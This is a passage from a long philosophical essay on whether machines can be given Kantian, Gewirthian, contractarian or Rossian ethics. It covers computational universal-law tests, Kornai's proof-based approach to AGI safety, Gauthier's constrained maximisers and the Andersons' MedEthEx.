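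Korsgaard therefore defends the practical reading, which needs only the purpose the agent already has. A man who kills for money wants to keep the money and live to spend it. In Olson's version of the argument, if everyone who wanted money killed for it, others would murder him for his. His method fails in the world he has willed, and the machine can show this without any premise about the value of life. Olson adopted the practical reading because it handles violence without a special kind of contradiction or a theory of natural purposes.

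The test does not handle all violence. A man who kills for revenge wants his enemy dead, and he could still achieve that if everyone took revenge in the same way. Korsgaard's sleepless parent is also a problem, because if every parent killed the noisy children, the parents would presumably sleep. According to Forschler's *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, Korsgaard admits difficulty with bad maxims whose purpose could still be achieved if everyone adopted them, and falls back on the thought that they are rarer than the ones the test catches. Forschler finds this inadequate for what is supposed to be the supreme principle of morality, and his objection seems right.

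Kant scholars have not settled on the practical reading either. Korsgaard says that Kant's texts contain language supporting all three readings and that he may not have noticed the differences, so her case is mainly philosophical. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to the text and that Korsgaard misunderstood the part natural purposes play in it. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, defends a further reading, on which the contradiction lies in willing both that the maxim be one's own and that it be a universal law. A programmer who writes a universal-law test into a machine therefore adopts one of these disputed readings.

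### Commonsense practical reasoning

On the practical reading, the machine has to work out whether a plan would succeed in an imaginary world. Strict deduction is poorly suited to this, because hardly anything about lenders and borrowers is true without exception. Powers's second proposal draws on nonmonotonic logic, in which a program can reach a conclusion on the evidence it has and withdraw it when it learns more. One of his sources was the default logic that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default rule has the form

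A : B / C

and it means: if A is known, and B is consistent with everything known, conclude C. For lending, a programmer might write

*x promises to repay : x is honest / the lender believes x.*

The input is now a maxim, some facts and a set of such rules. In the ordinary world, the facts include the man's promise and no evidence that he is dishonest, so the machine derives the conclusion that the lender will believe him and hand over the money. It then adds the assumption that everyone short of money makes false promises. Assuming that this man is honest is no longer consistent, so the rule does not apply, and the machine withdraws the conclusion that he gets his loan. His plan fails, and the output is "forbidden". Kant asked his reader to imagine something quite close to this, in which the lender laughs at the promise.

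The procedure's weak point is the choice of default rules. Suppose the programmer had added that people normally lend money to old friends, whether or not they expect to see it again. If the man's lender is an old friend, he gets the loan even in the world of universal lying, and the machine reports that he may lie. The added rule is plausible, since plenty of people do lend on those terms. The mistake is to count the loan as a success for the lie when the man would have got it without lying. A program that only checks whether the purpose is achieved will make this mistake until someone notices and adds a rule about causes.

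Default rules can also contain the moral verdicts that the test is meant to produce. "Killing is normally wrong, unless it is in self-defence" is an easy rule to write in this format, and it would improve the machine's answers. But the machine would then be relying on a list of rules about acts, with exceptions written in advance, which is what the test was meant to replace. For Powers's proposal to keep its advantage, the defaults must describe only how the world works, and the machine must use the test to reach its moral verdicts.

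Another difficulty is the amount of knowledge the procedure requires. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser asked whether Kant's theory could be computed. A machine would have to state its goal, its proposed means and the circumstances, and then determine whether the goal could still be achieved if everyone acted the same way. They thought this would take a good deal of knowledge about human psychology and the effects of actions in the world. For the false promise alone, the machine would have to account for the facts that lenders remember being cheated, that they talk to each other, and that most of them don't want to lose their money.

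This fits badly with Kant's claim that someone with no experience of the world could use the test. The person he describes would already know a great deal about promises from growing up among people who make them. The doubt was more discouraging in 2000, when someone would have had to type in all this background knowledge as rules. Language models can now supply much of it on request, but they do not store it as a list of default rules that a logic program can check, so Powers's design would still need a way to convert it into that form.

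### Coherence with the maxims already held

So far the machine has tested maxims one at a time. Powers's third proposal, which draws on the work of the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, has it test a new maxim against those it already holds, using a logic similar to belief revision. Belief revision is the study of how to change a set of beliefs when a new one conflicts with it. Someone who believes that all swans are white and then sees a black one has to give up some belief. The usual advice is to give up as little as possible and keep the beliefs that matter most to the rest.

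Here the machine takes as input a proposed maxim and the set of maxims already in force, and checks for conflicts between them. If it finds none, it adds the new maxim to the set. If it finds any, it must either reject the new maxim or drop existing ones to remove the conflict. It outputs the revised set and a verdict on the proposal.

Testing maxims as sets has an advantage over testing them singly. A man who refuses to help others because he likes his ease would still have plenty of ease if everyone refused, so Kant's argument against never helping anyone does not depend on the maxim defeating its own purpose. Forschler points out that universal refusal would frustrate the man's other purposes, some of which will need other people's help. The contradiction in such cases often comes from two or more maxims together, and a machine that tests one maxim at a time may miss it. Forschler has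 argued elsewhere that testing maxims as sets also catches many of the bad ones that troubled Korsgaard. A person who adopts a particular maxim also commits himself to more general ones, including the aim of living by the maxims he adopts, and those have to pass the test too.

But the quality of a coherent set of maxims depends on the ones the machine starts with. If it starts with almost none, it will accept almost anything, because a new maxim has nothing to conflict with. Bad maxims are worse, because they can lead the machine to reject good ones. Suppose it already holds "I will tell any lie that makes money" and "I will give up no profitable habit". A proposal to deal honestly with lenders conflicts with both, and the least disruptive change is to reject it. Two machines offered the same maxims in a different order might also end up with different principles, each set perfectly coherent.

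One could require every maxim to pass the universal-law test before it joins the set. That would deal with the swindler, but the machine would then rely mainly on one of the earlier designs. Or the programmer could rank the maxims in advance, so that the machine keeps honesty when it conflicts with profit. This ranking is a moral judgement too, and the logic of revision does not supply it. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* notes that it is unclear how a machine would carry out the update at all.

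### Whether the test yields any obligations

Powers wanted the machine to sort actions into three categories, but one of them, the obligatory, may be empty. Samuel Kahn, in *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests*, argues that if these tests were the only standards for judging maxims, we would never have a duty to adopt any particular maxim. He accepts that a maxim that fails them is forbidden, but he argues against the various attempts to derive a positive duty from this.

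Kant's formula tells us to act *only* on maxims that pass its test, which most naturally means that passing makes a maxim permissible. The crudest attempt to apply the formula as a procedure instead treats every maxim that passes as obligatory. Kahn's example is the set of maxims "sometimes to set the thermostat to X", with X running from 55 to 85 degrees. Presumably all 31 pass or fail together. If they pass, this reading gives us a duty to use every setting at some time, and if they fail, it is wrong to use any of them.

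Barbara Herman and Philip Stratton-Lake offer a better way to derive a duty to help. The maxim "never help anyone" fails the test, so we must adopt its contradictory, "sometimes help some others". A program using standard deontic logic would reason in much the same way. Kahn replies that this treats maxims like statements. One of two contradictory statements must be true, but an agent may hold neither of two contradictory maxims, because a maxim is a principle she represents to herself. In 300 BCE, for example, nobody had adopted either the maxim never to help the Nazis carry out the final solution or the maxim sometimes to help them, because nobody had the concepts. Showing that a maxim is forbidden therefore does not show that everyone must hold its contradictory.

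Perhaps, then, the duty falls only on someone who is deliberating about the matter and so has to choose. Kahn objects that this gives the same maxim conflicting statuses. In an invented case, a machine is considering giving exactly a tenth of its budget to famine relief. This is obligatory when the alternative is giving nothing to anyone in need, which fails the test, but merely permissible when the alternative is giving exactly a fifth, which passes.

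Kahn also argues that deducing a positive duty from the tests would require testing infinitely many maxims, with no fixed list to work through. This applies rather directly to computers. A machine that proves it may not refuse help for the sake of its own ease might still refuse for some other reason, and then for another. However, the argument rules out only checking the maxims one by one. Mathematicians prove things about infinitely many numbers without checking each, and a program might prove that *every* maxim of refusing all help fails, whatever its purpose. Kant's own argument seems to attempt such a proof, since it relies on needs that any human agent will have. It is much less clear whether his argument works for a machine that never needs anyone's help.

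Kahn leaves open whether a test that yields no positive duties is defective, and his argument does not apply to proposals, such as Mark Timmons's, that supplement the universal-law test with the formula of humanity. Powers's machine would still be worth having if it could only forbid actions. It would choose from a finite number of plans, and if every plan that left a child to drown failed the test, only plans to rescue the child would remain. This would be nearly as good as a duty to rescue, but only until the planner produced a new excuse for inaction that happened to pass.

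### Wrong maxims that pass

Forschler's main objection is more damaging, because it concerns what the test permits. He agrees with Kant that if a reason justifies an act for me, it must justify the act for anyone in the same conditions. Philosophers call this idea supervenience, meaning that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other respect. Forschler argues that Kant then replaced this idea with the universal-law test, under which a maxim passes if I could will it in a world where my adopting it made everyone else adopt it too. That is only one peculiar possible situation, and nobody has ever been in it. A maxim that would cause no trouble in that situation may still cause a great deal in the actual world.

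Another invented maxim is "I will never start a fight, and I will kill anyone who starts one with me, so that people leave me in peace." If everyone adopts it, nobody starts a fight, so nobody dies and everyone is left in peace. The action remains conceivable and its purpose is fully achieved. In the actual world, where not everyone has adopted the maxim, a machine that followed it would kill a drunk who shoved it. The test misses this harm because it assumes that everyone follows the maxim, which leaves nobody for the maxim to harm.

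A Kantian might say that no rational agent could will a license to kill over a shove, since he might one day lose his temper. This is a reasonable thing to say, but it brings back the people who fail to comply, which is Forschler's point. He would have us ask whether we can accept the maxim for any possible agent in any possible situation, including situations where others behave badly. (He also thinks that Kant's version makes the will depend on a contingent condition, and so makes Kant's own ethics heteronomous.)

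Forschler's replacement seems better as ethics but worse as a specification for a program. Powers's machine had to work out what would happen in one imaginary world, which was already hard. A machine that followed Forschler would have to consider a maxim in every world where it might apply. Designers could restrict it to a sample, such as worlds in which half the people comply or only a few do. This would rule out the killer's maxim above, but somebody would have to choose the sample.

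### A criterion or a procedure

Many Kantians would say that these difficulties arise from using the test for something it was never meant to do. Kant warned that applying moral laws takes judgement sharpened by experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on his ethics, he thought that answering "What ought I to do?" requires much more than the fundamental principle. When he set out particular duties in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he did not simply run the test on a series of maxims. Korsgaard notes that for duties of virtue, such as respect for others, he mostly used the concepts of the formula of humanity and worked through cases. Allen Wood goes further and regards the universal-law formulas as only provisional statements of the categorical imperative, partly because they yield no positive duties.

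Kahn, following Timmons, distinguishes a moral criterion, which explains why a maxim is right or wrong, from a decision procedure, which enables someone to find out which it is. A legal definition of murder, for example, is a criterion. It settles what makes a killing a murder, but a detective who knows it still has to find out what happened. The universal-law test might be a correct criterion even if no one can turn it into a reliable procedure, which is what Powers needs.

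Powers could answer that people also apply the test roughly and with incomplete knowledge, and that he asked only for a simulacrum of that. This is a fair reply, but a person who gets an absurd result from the test, such as permission to kill someone over a shove, will usually go back and question the maxim or the way she imagined the world. Powers's consistency machine cannot detect that a result is absurd. His coherence machine might, if it already contained a maxim against killing, but someone would have had to supply that maxim.

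People can also make the judgement themselves. Sanwoolu proposes using the categorical imperative to guide the creation of the maxims that govern an AI system's actions, and to test whether they can be universal laws. If people write and test those maxims before the machine acts, they can reject any they recognise as absurd. The machine would then follow maxims that had passed Kant's test without applying the test itself.

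## The view that reason alone commits any agent to morality

Every design so far requires somebody to put a moral principle into the machine, as a law, a list of duties or a test for maxims. Some philosophers have hoped this would be unnecessary. If acting for reasons already commits an agent to morality, a machine that reasons well enough can work out that commitment for itself, just as it can work out that there is no largest prime number. This hope should appeal to anyone who shares Wiener's doubt that a machine can be both very clever and obedient, because a cleverer machine would understand its obligations better.

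Kant held a version of this view, and several later writers have tried to establish it with shorter arguments. Alan Gewirth started from what anyone needs in order to act, John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim from what makes a reason coherent, and David Gauthier from self-interest.

### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth (1912–2004) was an American philosopher who set out his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He addressed it to anyone who acts voluntarily for a purpose, and he did not assume that the purpose is a decent one. The agent reasons in the first person:

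1. I am acting for some purpose.
2. I regard the purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. Without some freedom and well-being, I could not pursue this purpose or any other.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means that others ought at least not to interfere with them.
6. My reason for claiming the right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
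7. So I must accept that every other agent has the same right.

Gewirth called the conclusion the principle of generic consistency. It requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect, as well as its own.

Suppose a machine runs a warehouse, and its one purpose is to ship parcels. It can't ship anything if someone cuts its power or locks it out of its controls, so on Gewirth's argument it has to claim a right against such interference. But the people who work there have purposes too. If having purposes gives the machine its right, they have the same right, and it may not lock them in to get the parcels out faster, even if nobody programmed it to care about them.

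Gewirth argued that an agent must *think* it has rights, because denying them would contradict what it accepts by acting at all. He did not argue from the outside that agents have rights. Because his argument relies on what the agent itself accepts, it seems to suit machines, which may have no moral feelings to appeal to.

### From "I need this" to "I have a right to this"

The first four steps are fairly safe. The fifth needs support because it introduces rights, which the argument has not mentioned before. A course handout, Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), supports it with an indirect proof. If I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone, I accept that they may interfere, and so that I may go without these goods. But I have already said that I must have them, so I have contradicted myself and have to withdraw the denial.

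Here "I must have it" does not contradict "they may take it," because the first states a need and the second a permission. A woman can consistently say that she must have the last seat on the train, because otherwise she will miss her interview, and that the other passengers may take it. Gewirth could answer that she does not need the seat for everything she will ever do. But two castaways may each need the only lifejacket, without which they will drown and never act again, and each can still consistently think "I must have it" and "he does nothing wrong if he tries to take it."

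Gewirth replied to commentators that the rights are at first only prudential. The agent claims them because of its own needs, and they become moral rights at a later step. That makes the fifth step sound more modest, but even a prudential right includes a claim about how others ought to behave. If that "ought" is supposed to give other people a reason to refrain, the agent's needs have not yet supplied one. If it rests only on the agent's own reasons, "they ought to refrain" just means "I need them to refrain". Extending that to everyone shows only that every agent needs others to refrain, which the warehouse machine could accept and still lock the doors.

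Critics have also attacked the last two steps. A critique that shares its main title with Gewirth's book, *Reason and Morality*, argues that an agent could claim its rights on some narrower ground than being an agent, and so avoid granting them to everyone. A machine might claim rights because it is more intelligent than people, for example. In a summary quoted by Toddington, Gewirth replied that every agent must claim the rights "for the sufficient reason that he is a prospective agent". The machine would need its freedom just as much if it were stupid, so intelligence can't be the real ground of its claim. This answer looks sound as long as need supports a claim of right, so it depends on the fifth step. Gewirth's defenders know that this step is the contested one. Beyleveld's *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991) has three chapters on objections to the stage that introduces rights,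 and one chapter each on objections to the stages before and after it.

### Kornai's proposal

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, the computer scientist András Kornai (2014) suggested using Gewirth's argument to restrain artificial general intelligence, meaning machines at least as capable of purposive action and reasoning as people. He wanted a guarantee that such machines would not threaten humanity's existence, rather than a complete ethics, and he thought only mathematics could provide it. By his estimate, safety required no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to only about twelve digits, so no physical lock could be that reliable.

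Kornai hoped to bind machines to Gewirth's principle by turning the argument for it into a formal proof. This would give a mathematical guarantee, like our knowledge that no machine will square the circle with ruler and compass, however capable it is. The machine's goals would not matter, since Gewirth's argument applies to an agent with any purpose at all. One critic had complained that Gewirth reduces moral evil to logical error. Kornai replied that he wanted exactly this, because more competent machines would then behave better and restrain the less competent ones.

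The comparison with geometry is flawed, however, because an agent can be inconsistent and still achieve its aims. Gewirth's argument, if it works, shows what an agent must accept to be consistent. A machine that contradicts itself may still succeed in killing someone, whereas a machine that tries to square the circle will fail whatever it believes about geometry.

Kornai recognized this difficulty. He called the pain of contradiction "relatively mild" and observed that people live with contradiction all the time, for example when they eat cheesecake while thinking "I know I shouldn't". He also quoted the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that someone willing to be called irrational can happily keep his beliefs. As a remedy, Kornai tentatively proposed a further theorem, which nobody has proved, that no system of logic can prove more than its rivals unless it also proves Gewirth's principle.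 Machines that accepted the principle would then reason better than the others, outcompete them and restrain them. But the theorem would show only that the best reasoners can prove the principle, and a machine could prove it and still ignore it.

Another difficulty Kornai raised is that the principle protects humans only if the machine recognises them as agents. People who want to deny their enemies' rights often start by calling them subhuman, and he asked what would stop a machine from doing the same to humanity. He considered building the ability to recognise agents so deeply into machines that they would not want to lose it, much as few people would give up a large part of their brain. He also hoped that someone might deduce a duty to give the benefit of the doubt to anything that looks and acts like an agent. Until someone does, designers have to supply this part of the machine's morality.

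### What the computer-checked proof assumes

Kornai had asked for a formal version of Gewirth's argument, and the logicians David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller produced one. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded it for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. They added a proof of a stronger variant in April 2019. The argument is valid, and a standard laptop can verify it in under a second. But a proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The premises appear in Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*. In plain words, they are:

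- Any purpose an agent acts on is good for that agent.
- Anything the agent needs for a good purpose is also good for it.
- Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose, and it is possible both to have them and to lack them.
- Being an agent is essential to whatever is one, so an agent counts as an agent from everyone's point of view.
- If something is possible, then it ought to come about, given that it is necessarily good for some agent.
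- If something ought to come about, then it ought to be possible.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is impossible in the circumstances.

In this argument, a right to something is an obligation on everyone not to interfere with the holder's having it. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so they ought to come about. They therefore ought to be possible, so nobody ought to interfere with them, which means I have a right to them.

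Fuenmayor and Benzmüller reported that they had to add some of these premises to make the argument valid. One is that whatever is necessarily good for an agent ought to come about. This is the disputed step from need to right, stated as an axiom. The "ought" in their logic does not belong to any particular agent, and a few lines later it applies to other people, who ought not to interfere. So although they call the obligation "instrumental", it is stronger than the claim that I ought to look after what I need. The warehouse machine could accept that its power supply is necessarily good for it but deny that it therefore ought, without qualification, to have power.

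The added premise about interference is odd in a different way. It implies that if a landslide traps a hiker with no hope of escape, somebody is interfering with her well-being. A better definition could probably fix this, but it is much less clear how to fix the premise about "ought" without assuming what Gewirth set out to prove.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller said that they were not defending Gewirth and wanted to show that a computer could handle a complicated ethical theory. They called the problems they had fixed minor, which may be fair as far as the logic goes. But the problems matter a good deal for Kornai's plan. He had stressed in 2014 that Gewirth aimed to derive the principle without any further axioms, and the proof does not show that a machine that rejects one of the added axioms is irrational.

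### Hooker and Kim on true autonomy

Hooker and Kim avoid the language of rights and begin with the difference between action and mere behaviour. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, point out that chemistry and biology are all we need to explain a mosquito's bite. A hiccup has only physical causes too. But if a man holds his breath to stop the hiccups, we can explain what he does in two ways: by what happens in his brain, and by his reasons. Behaviour that has this second kind of explanation is action. Their main argument has four steps:

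1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

Hooker and Kim's idea of autonomy is close to Kant's. They fear machines that have only operational autonomy, which they call independence. They think a truly autonomous machine would be safe, because an unethical machine would not really be acting.

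The third step depends on what they call the universality of reason, an idea Forschler shares with Kant. On this idea, reasons that justify an action for me justify it for anyone to whom those reasons apply. From this they derive the generalisation principle, which requires me to be rational in believing that my reasons are consistent with everyone who has them acting as I do.

They had already put the principle into logical notation in an earlier paper. There, Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), wanted an alternative to machines that rely on ethicists' intuitions, and they treated the human programmer, not the machine, as the agent with obligations. Agent *a*'s plan passes only if

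◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) ).

C stands for the reasons and A for the action. The part beginning with ∀x means everyone takes those reasons to justify the action. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. His plan fails because he can't rationally believe that he would still get away with it if everyone with those reasons stole watches, since the shop would lock the watches up. This is much like Korsgaard's practical reading of Kant, with the agent's reasons in place of the purpose.

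The principle does not forbid every lie. Office workers in Amsterdam lied to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank's family was hiding. They lied to avoid giving the family away, and lying would still achieve this if everyone in their position did it, even if the police stopped believing such lies.

Hooker and Kim's autonomy principle forbids an agent from adopting a plan that it must rationally believe interferes with another agent's plan. Because plans have conditions, the principle permits some coercion. If you plan to cross the road provided no car is coming, a robot that pulls you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed does not interfere with your plan. Coercion also doesn't violate the principle if you have given informed consent or if it prevents *only* unethical behaviour. A robot may therefore grab your arm to stop you stealing a phone, but it may not lock you in a closet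 to stop you cheating on your taxes, because that would also prevent many innocent actions.

The argument for this principle again relies on universality. If I violate your autonomy for some reason, you might have the same reason to violate mine. I would then be endorsing the violation of my own autonomy, and so deciding not to do what I have decided to do.

The idea that reasons are universal is too weak to support either argument. A chess player who thinks that wanting to win justifies taking her opponent's queen must grant that the same desire justifies his taking hers. But she need not want him to take it, and she will do her best to prevent it. An egoistic machine could reason this way in all its dealings with others.

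The second step of the main argument is also doubtful. We often explain people's lies by their reasons. "He lied because it was convenient" is usually a good explanation, and it remains good when we notice that the lie would not work if everyone told it. If Hooker and Kim were right, such a lie would not be an action, and it would be hard to see why we blame the liar. They can define true autonomy so that it excludes wrongdoing, but a machine that fails to be truly autonomous may still plan, deceive and achieve its goals. The definition therefore protects us only if somebody makes the machine satisfy it.

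### McDonald's reply

The philosopher Fritz McDonald criticised the principles themselves, as stated in the 2018 paper and in *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021). Both papers also include a utilitarian principle, which requires an agent to choose, from the plans that pass the other tests, one that it can rationally believe will produce at least as much utility as any other.

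One of McDonald's objections is that the principles require a machine to judge what it is rational to believe and what other agents take as reasons, which in 2022 he thought was beyond existing AI. Language models can now discuss such questions at length, so this objection is somewhat weaker. His counterexamples are no weaker, because they would apply even to a machine with perfect judgement.

In one of McDonald's examples, two guests at a party both want the last piece of brie. The first to reach the table takes it and defeats the other's plan, but he has done nothing wrong. McDonald concludes that the autonomy principle forbids too much. Hooker and Kim could reply that each guest's real plan was "if I get there first, I'll take the brie". The guests can't both get there first, so their plans don't conflict, just as yours and the robot's don't when it pulls you back from the car. This reply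 seems right for the brie. But people who bring a packed lunch to work don't plan to eat it only if they get to the fridge first, because the lunch belongs to them. A machine would therefore need to know who is entitled to what before it could apply the principle correctly.

McDonald also argues that the principles permit too much. Ignoring people in need passes the generalisation test, and Hooker and Kim have no equivalent of Kant's further check on what we can rationally will. Their utilitarian principle would usually require helping, but it is hard to see why someone who does not try to maximise everybody's happiness is not acting for a reason.

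Two further cases are about cars. In "Lock", a buyer agrees to terms under which her car will keep her locked in unless what she does next will most benefit the greatest number of people. In "Veer", everyone agrees that a car about to crash may swerve into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than people inside. McDonald argues that both arrangements pass all three tests but are still wrong because they treat people merely as means. He recommends giving more weight to Kant's formula of humanity.

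"Lock" is the better example. The buyer has signed away her later choices for other people's benefit, and her consent does not seem to make that right. Hooker and Kim require the consent itself to be a coherent plan, so they would have to show that hers is incoherent. In "Veer" it is less obvious that the car *uses* the pedestrians, because an empty pavement would have saved the passengers just as well. If people can disagree about this, McDonald's own remedy will be hard to build. He admits that a machine would need ethical insight to tell who is a person and when someone is treating a person merely as a means.

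### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify morality without any special idea of reason. He granted that a rational agent simply tries to satisfy its own preferences, and argued that it will do better if it accepts some moral constraints. His main example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

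A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two straightforward maximisers, who always take the higher-scoring option, therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 2. Gauthier proposed that they become constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return and defect against everyone else, so that two of them get 2 each.

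This works only if players can tell what kind of player they face. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets exploited. In all other meetings, both players defect. The average payoffs are then

- constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
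- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq

so constraint pays when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r. If half the population is constrained, its members must recognise each other more than three times as often as they fall for a cheat. If only a tenth is, they must do so more than eleven times as often. Morality is a harder bargain for the first few who try it.

It is also unclear why a rational agent should keep its side once the other player has cooperated, since defecting still yields 3 instead of 2. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many philosophers found this unconvincing for people, but it is more convincing for a simple program, which has no further decision to make once someone has written its rule. A machine that can rewrite its own rules will still have to decide whether to keep its side.

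Peter Danielson tested Gauthier's idea in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote the players as computer programs that could inspect one another's decision procedures before moving, so they could recognise one another without guessing. He also added the reciprocal cooperator, a player Gauthier had not recommended, which cooperates only when the other player's cooperation depends on its own. The table gives the payoff to each player on the left when it meets each player along the top.

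| | Unconditional cooperator | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator | Defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Constrained maximiser | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | **3** | 2 | 2 | 1 | **8** |
| Defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The players differ most in how they treat the unconditional cooperator. A constrained maximiser cooperates with it because it will cooperate. A reciprocal cooperator checks whether the other player would cooperate even with a defector. The unconditional cooperator would, so the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 3. A constrained maximiser would predict that defection and defect too, so the reciprocal cooperator has to cooperate with it to get 2.

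Gauthier was right that constraint can beat plain defection. Here it scores 7 to defection's 6. But he argued for constraint because it benefits the agent, and by that reasoning an agent should also exploit unconditional cooperators. Exploitation loses its advantage if there are no unconditional cooperators, since the other two cooperative players then do equally well. But it is never a disadvantage in these games, so a self-interested agent has no reason to give it up.

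This undermines the hope that self-interest will make a powerful machine treat us well. The reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with players who can withhold their own cooperation. If a machine could take what it wanted from people without their cooperation, they would be in the position of the unconditional cooperators. Gauthier accepted a similar consequence of his theory, which places animals and others who cannot take part in mutual benefit outside morality.

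### Whether intelligence fixes an agent's ends

The most common objection to all such projects comes from David Hume, who wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On his view, we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not what to want. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a version for machines, called the orthogonality thesis. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes it as the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine might have shipping parcels as its only goal.

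The thesis is not an objection to Gauthier, who agreed with Hume that reason does not determine our ends. His constrained maximiser can want anything, and it accepts constraint as an effective way to get what it wants. The drawback is that it behaves well only as long as constraint serves its ends.

Hooker and Kim can also accept the thesis, if "intelligence" means skill at reaching ends. They would say that a machine with that skill but no coherent reasons is independent but not autonomous. Their definition survives, but if the thesis is right, we cannot rely on machines becoming ethical simply by becoming more capable. Hooker and Kim do not really claim that they will, and conclude that *we* must ensure that machines have true autonomy as well as independence.

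Gewirth argues that an agent with any end is committed to respecting others. Differences between agents' ends are therefore no objection to his argument. If he is correct, a sufficiently rational machine could not consistently ship parcels without regard for others, and Kornai said that the argument would then "trump" the orthogonality thesis for machines able to follow it. He added that intelligence and goals are somewhat related in people, citing a negative correlation between IQ and crime. That is weak evidence, since the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and intelligent people may avoid crime for other reasons, such as fear of prison. Kornai's case therefore depends on Gewirth's proof, which in turn depends on the step from need to right.

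Even a sound proof would leave Hume's question about motivation unanswered. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, treat this as an engineering problem. They imagine a machine with one part that pursues drives and goals and another that proves theorems, including Gewirth's. They note that in people, drives often override reason. Nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath, because a more primitive part of the brain takes over. But people also volunteer for dangerous missions on principle, so reason sometimes overrides drives. They think ethical behaviour may require the theorem-proving part to overrule the other, and they propose testing different arrangements in a closed environment where the machine can only prove theorems. The plan is sensible, but it means that the machine's designers, and not reason alone, would decide whether the proof has any authority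 over its actions.

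## The view that a machine should weigh several duties

W. D. Ross thought it was a mistake to try to derive all our duties from one principle, as Kant and Gewirth each hoped to do. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) wrote that a moral theory should "fit the facts", meaning our considered moral convictions, even if this makes it less simple. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way he could help the victims of an accident. Most people think he should stop and help. As Ross read Kant, the duty to keep promises allows no such exception. A theory on which our only duty is to produce the most good does allow it, but that theory also requires us to break a promise if keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. Ross doubted that anyone really believes this.

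On Ross's own account, the man has two prima facie duties, one to keep his promise and one to relieve distress. Each would settle what he ought to do if nothing else mattered morally. When they conflict, his actual duty is to follow whichever is weightier in the circumstances. Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas breaking a promise really does count against an act, even when the act is right.

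LaChat preferred Ross's list of duties to Asimov's laws, though Ross did not claim that the list was complete. Ross thought mature people can see that promises count, much as they can see that an axiom of geometry is true. But keeping a promise can be wrong because of other features of the act, whereas a triangle with two equal sides always has two equal angles. Nearly every act has some features that count for it and others that count against it, and Ross did not fully rank the duties because he knew of no principle for combining these features. He compared the problem to judging a poem, whose merit nobody can deduce from a list of its good and bad lines. He thought we can only study the situation until we form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is weightier.

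A programmer can write down Ross's duties, but not the judgement a person uses to choose between them. The Andersons, the philosopher and computer scientist who had criticised Asimov's laws, agreed with Ross that there are several duties and that any of them can be overridden. But they thought the lack of a decision rule was a serious fault, because two duties could require opposite actions from a machine, and a person could justify almost anything by declaring the duty in its favour the weightiest. From the mid-2000s they tried to supply the rule by having a program learn it from cases that ethicists had already judged.

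### MedEthEx

The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, was utilitarian. Much like Gips's formula, it multiplied each person's pleasure or displeasure by how likely it was. The Andersons gave up utilitarianism because it could permit killing one person to save five.

Their next program, MedEthEx, advised on a single kind of dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. Should she try again to change his mind, or accept his decision as final? Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, chose medicine partly because medical ethicists agree with each other more than other applied ethicists do. They took their duties from the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose list is shorter than Ross's. Three of those duties bear on this dilemma:

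- nonmaleficence, the duty not to cause harm, which here includes preventing it;
- beneficence, the duty to improve the patient's quality of life;
- respect for the patient's autonomy.

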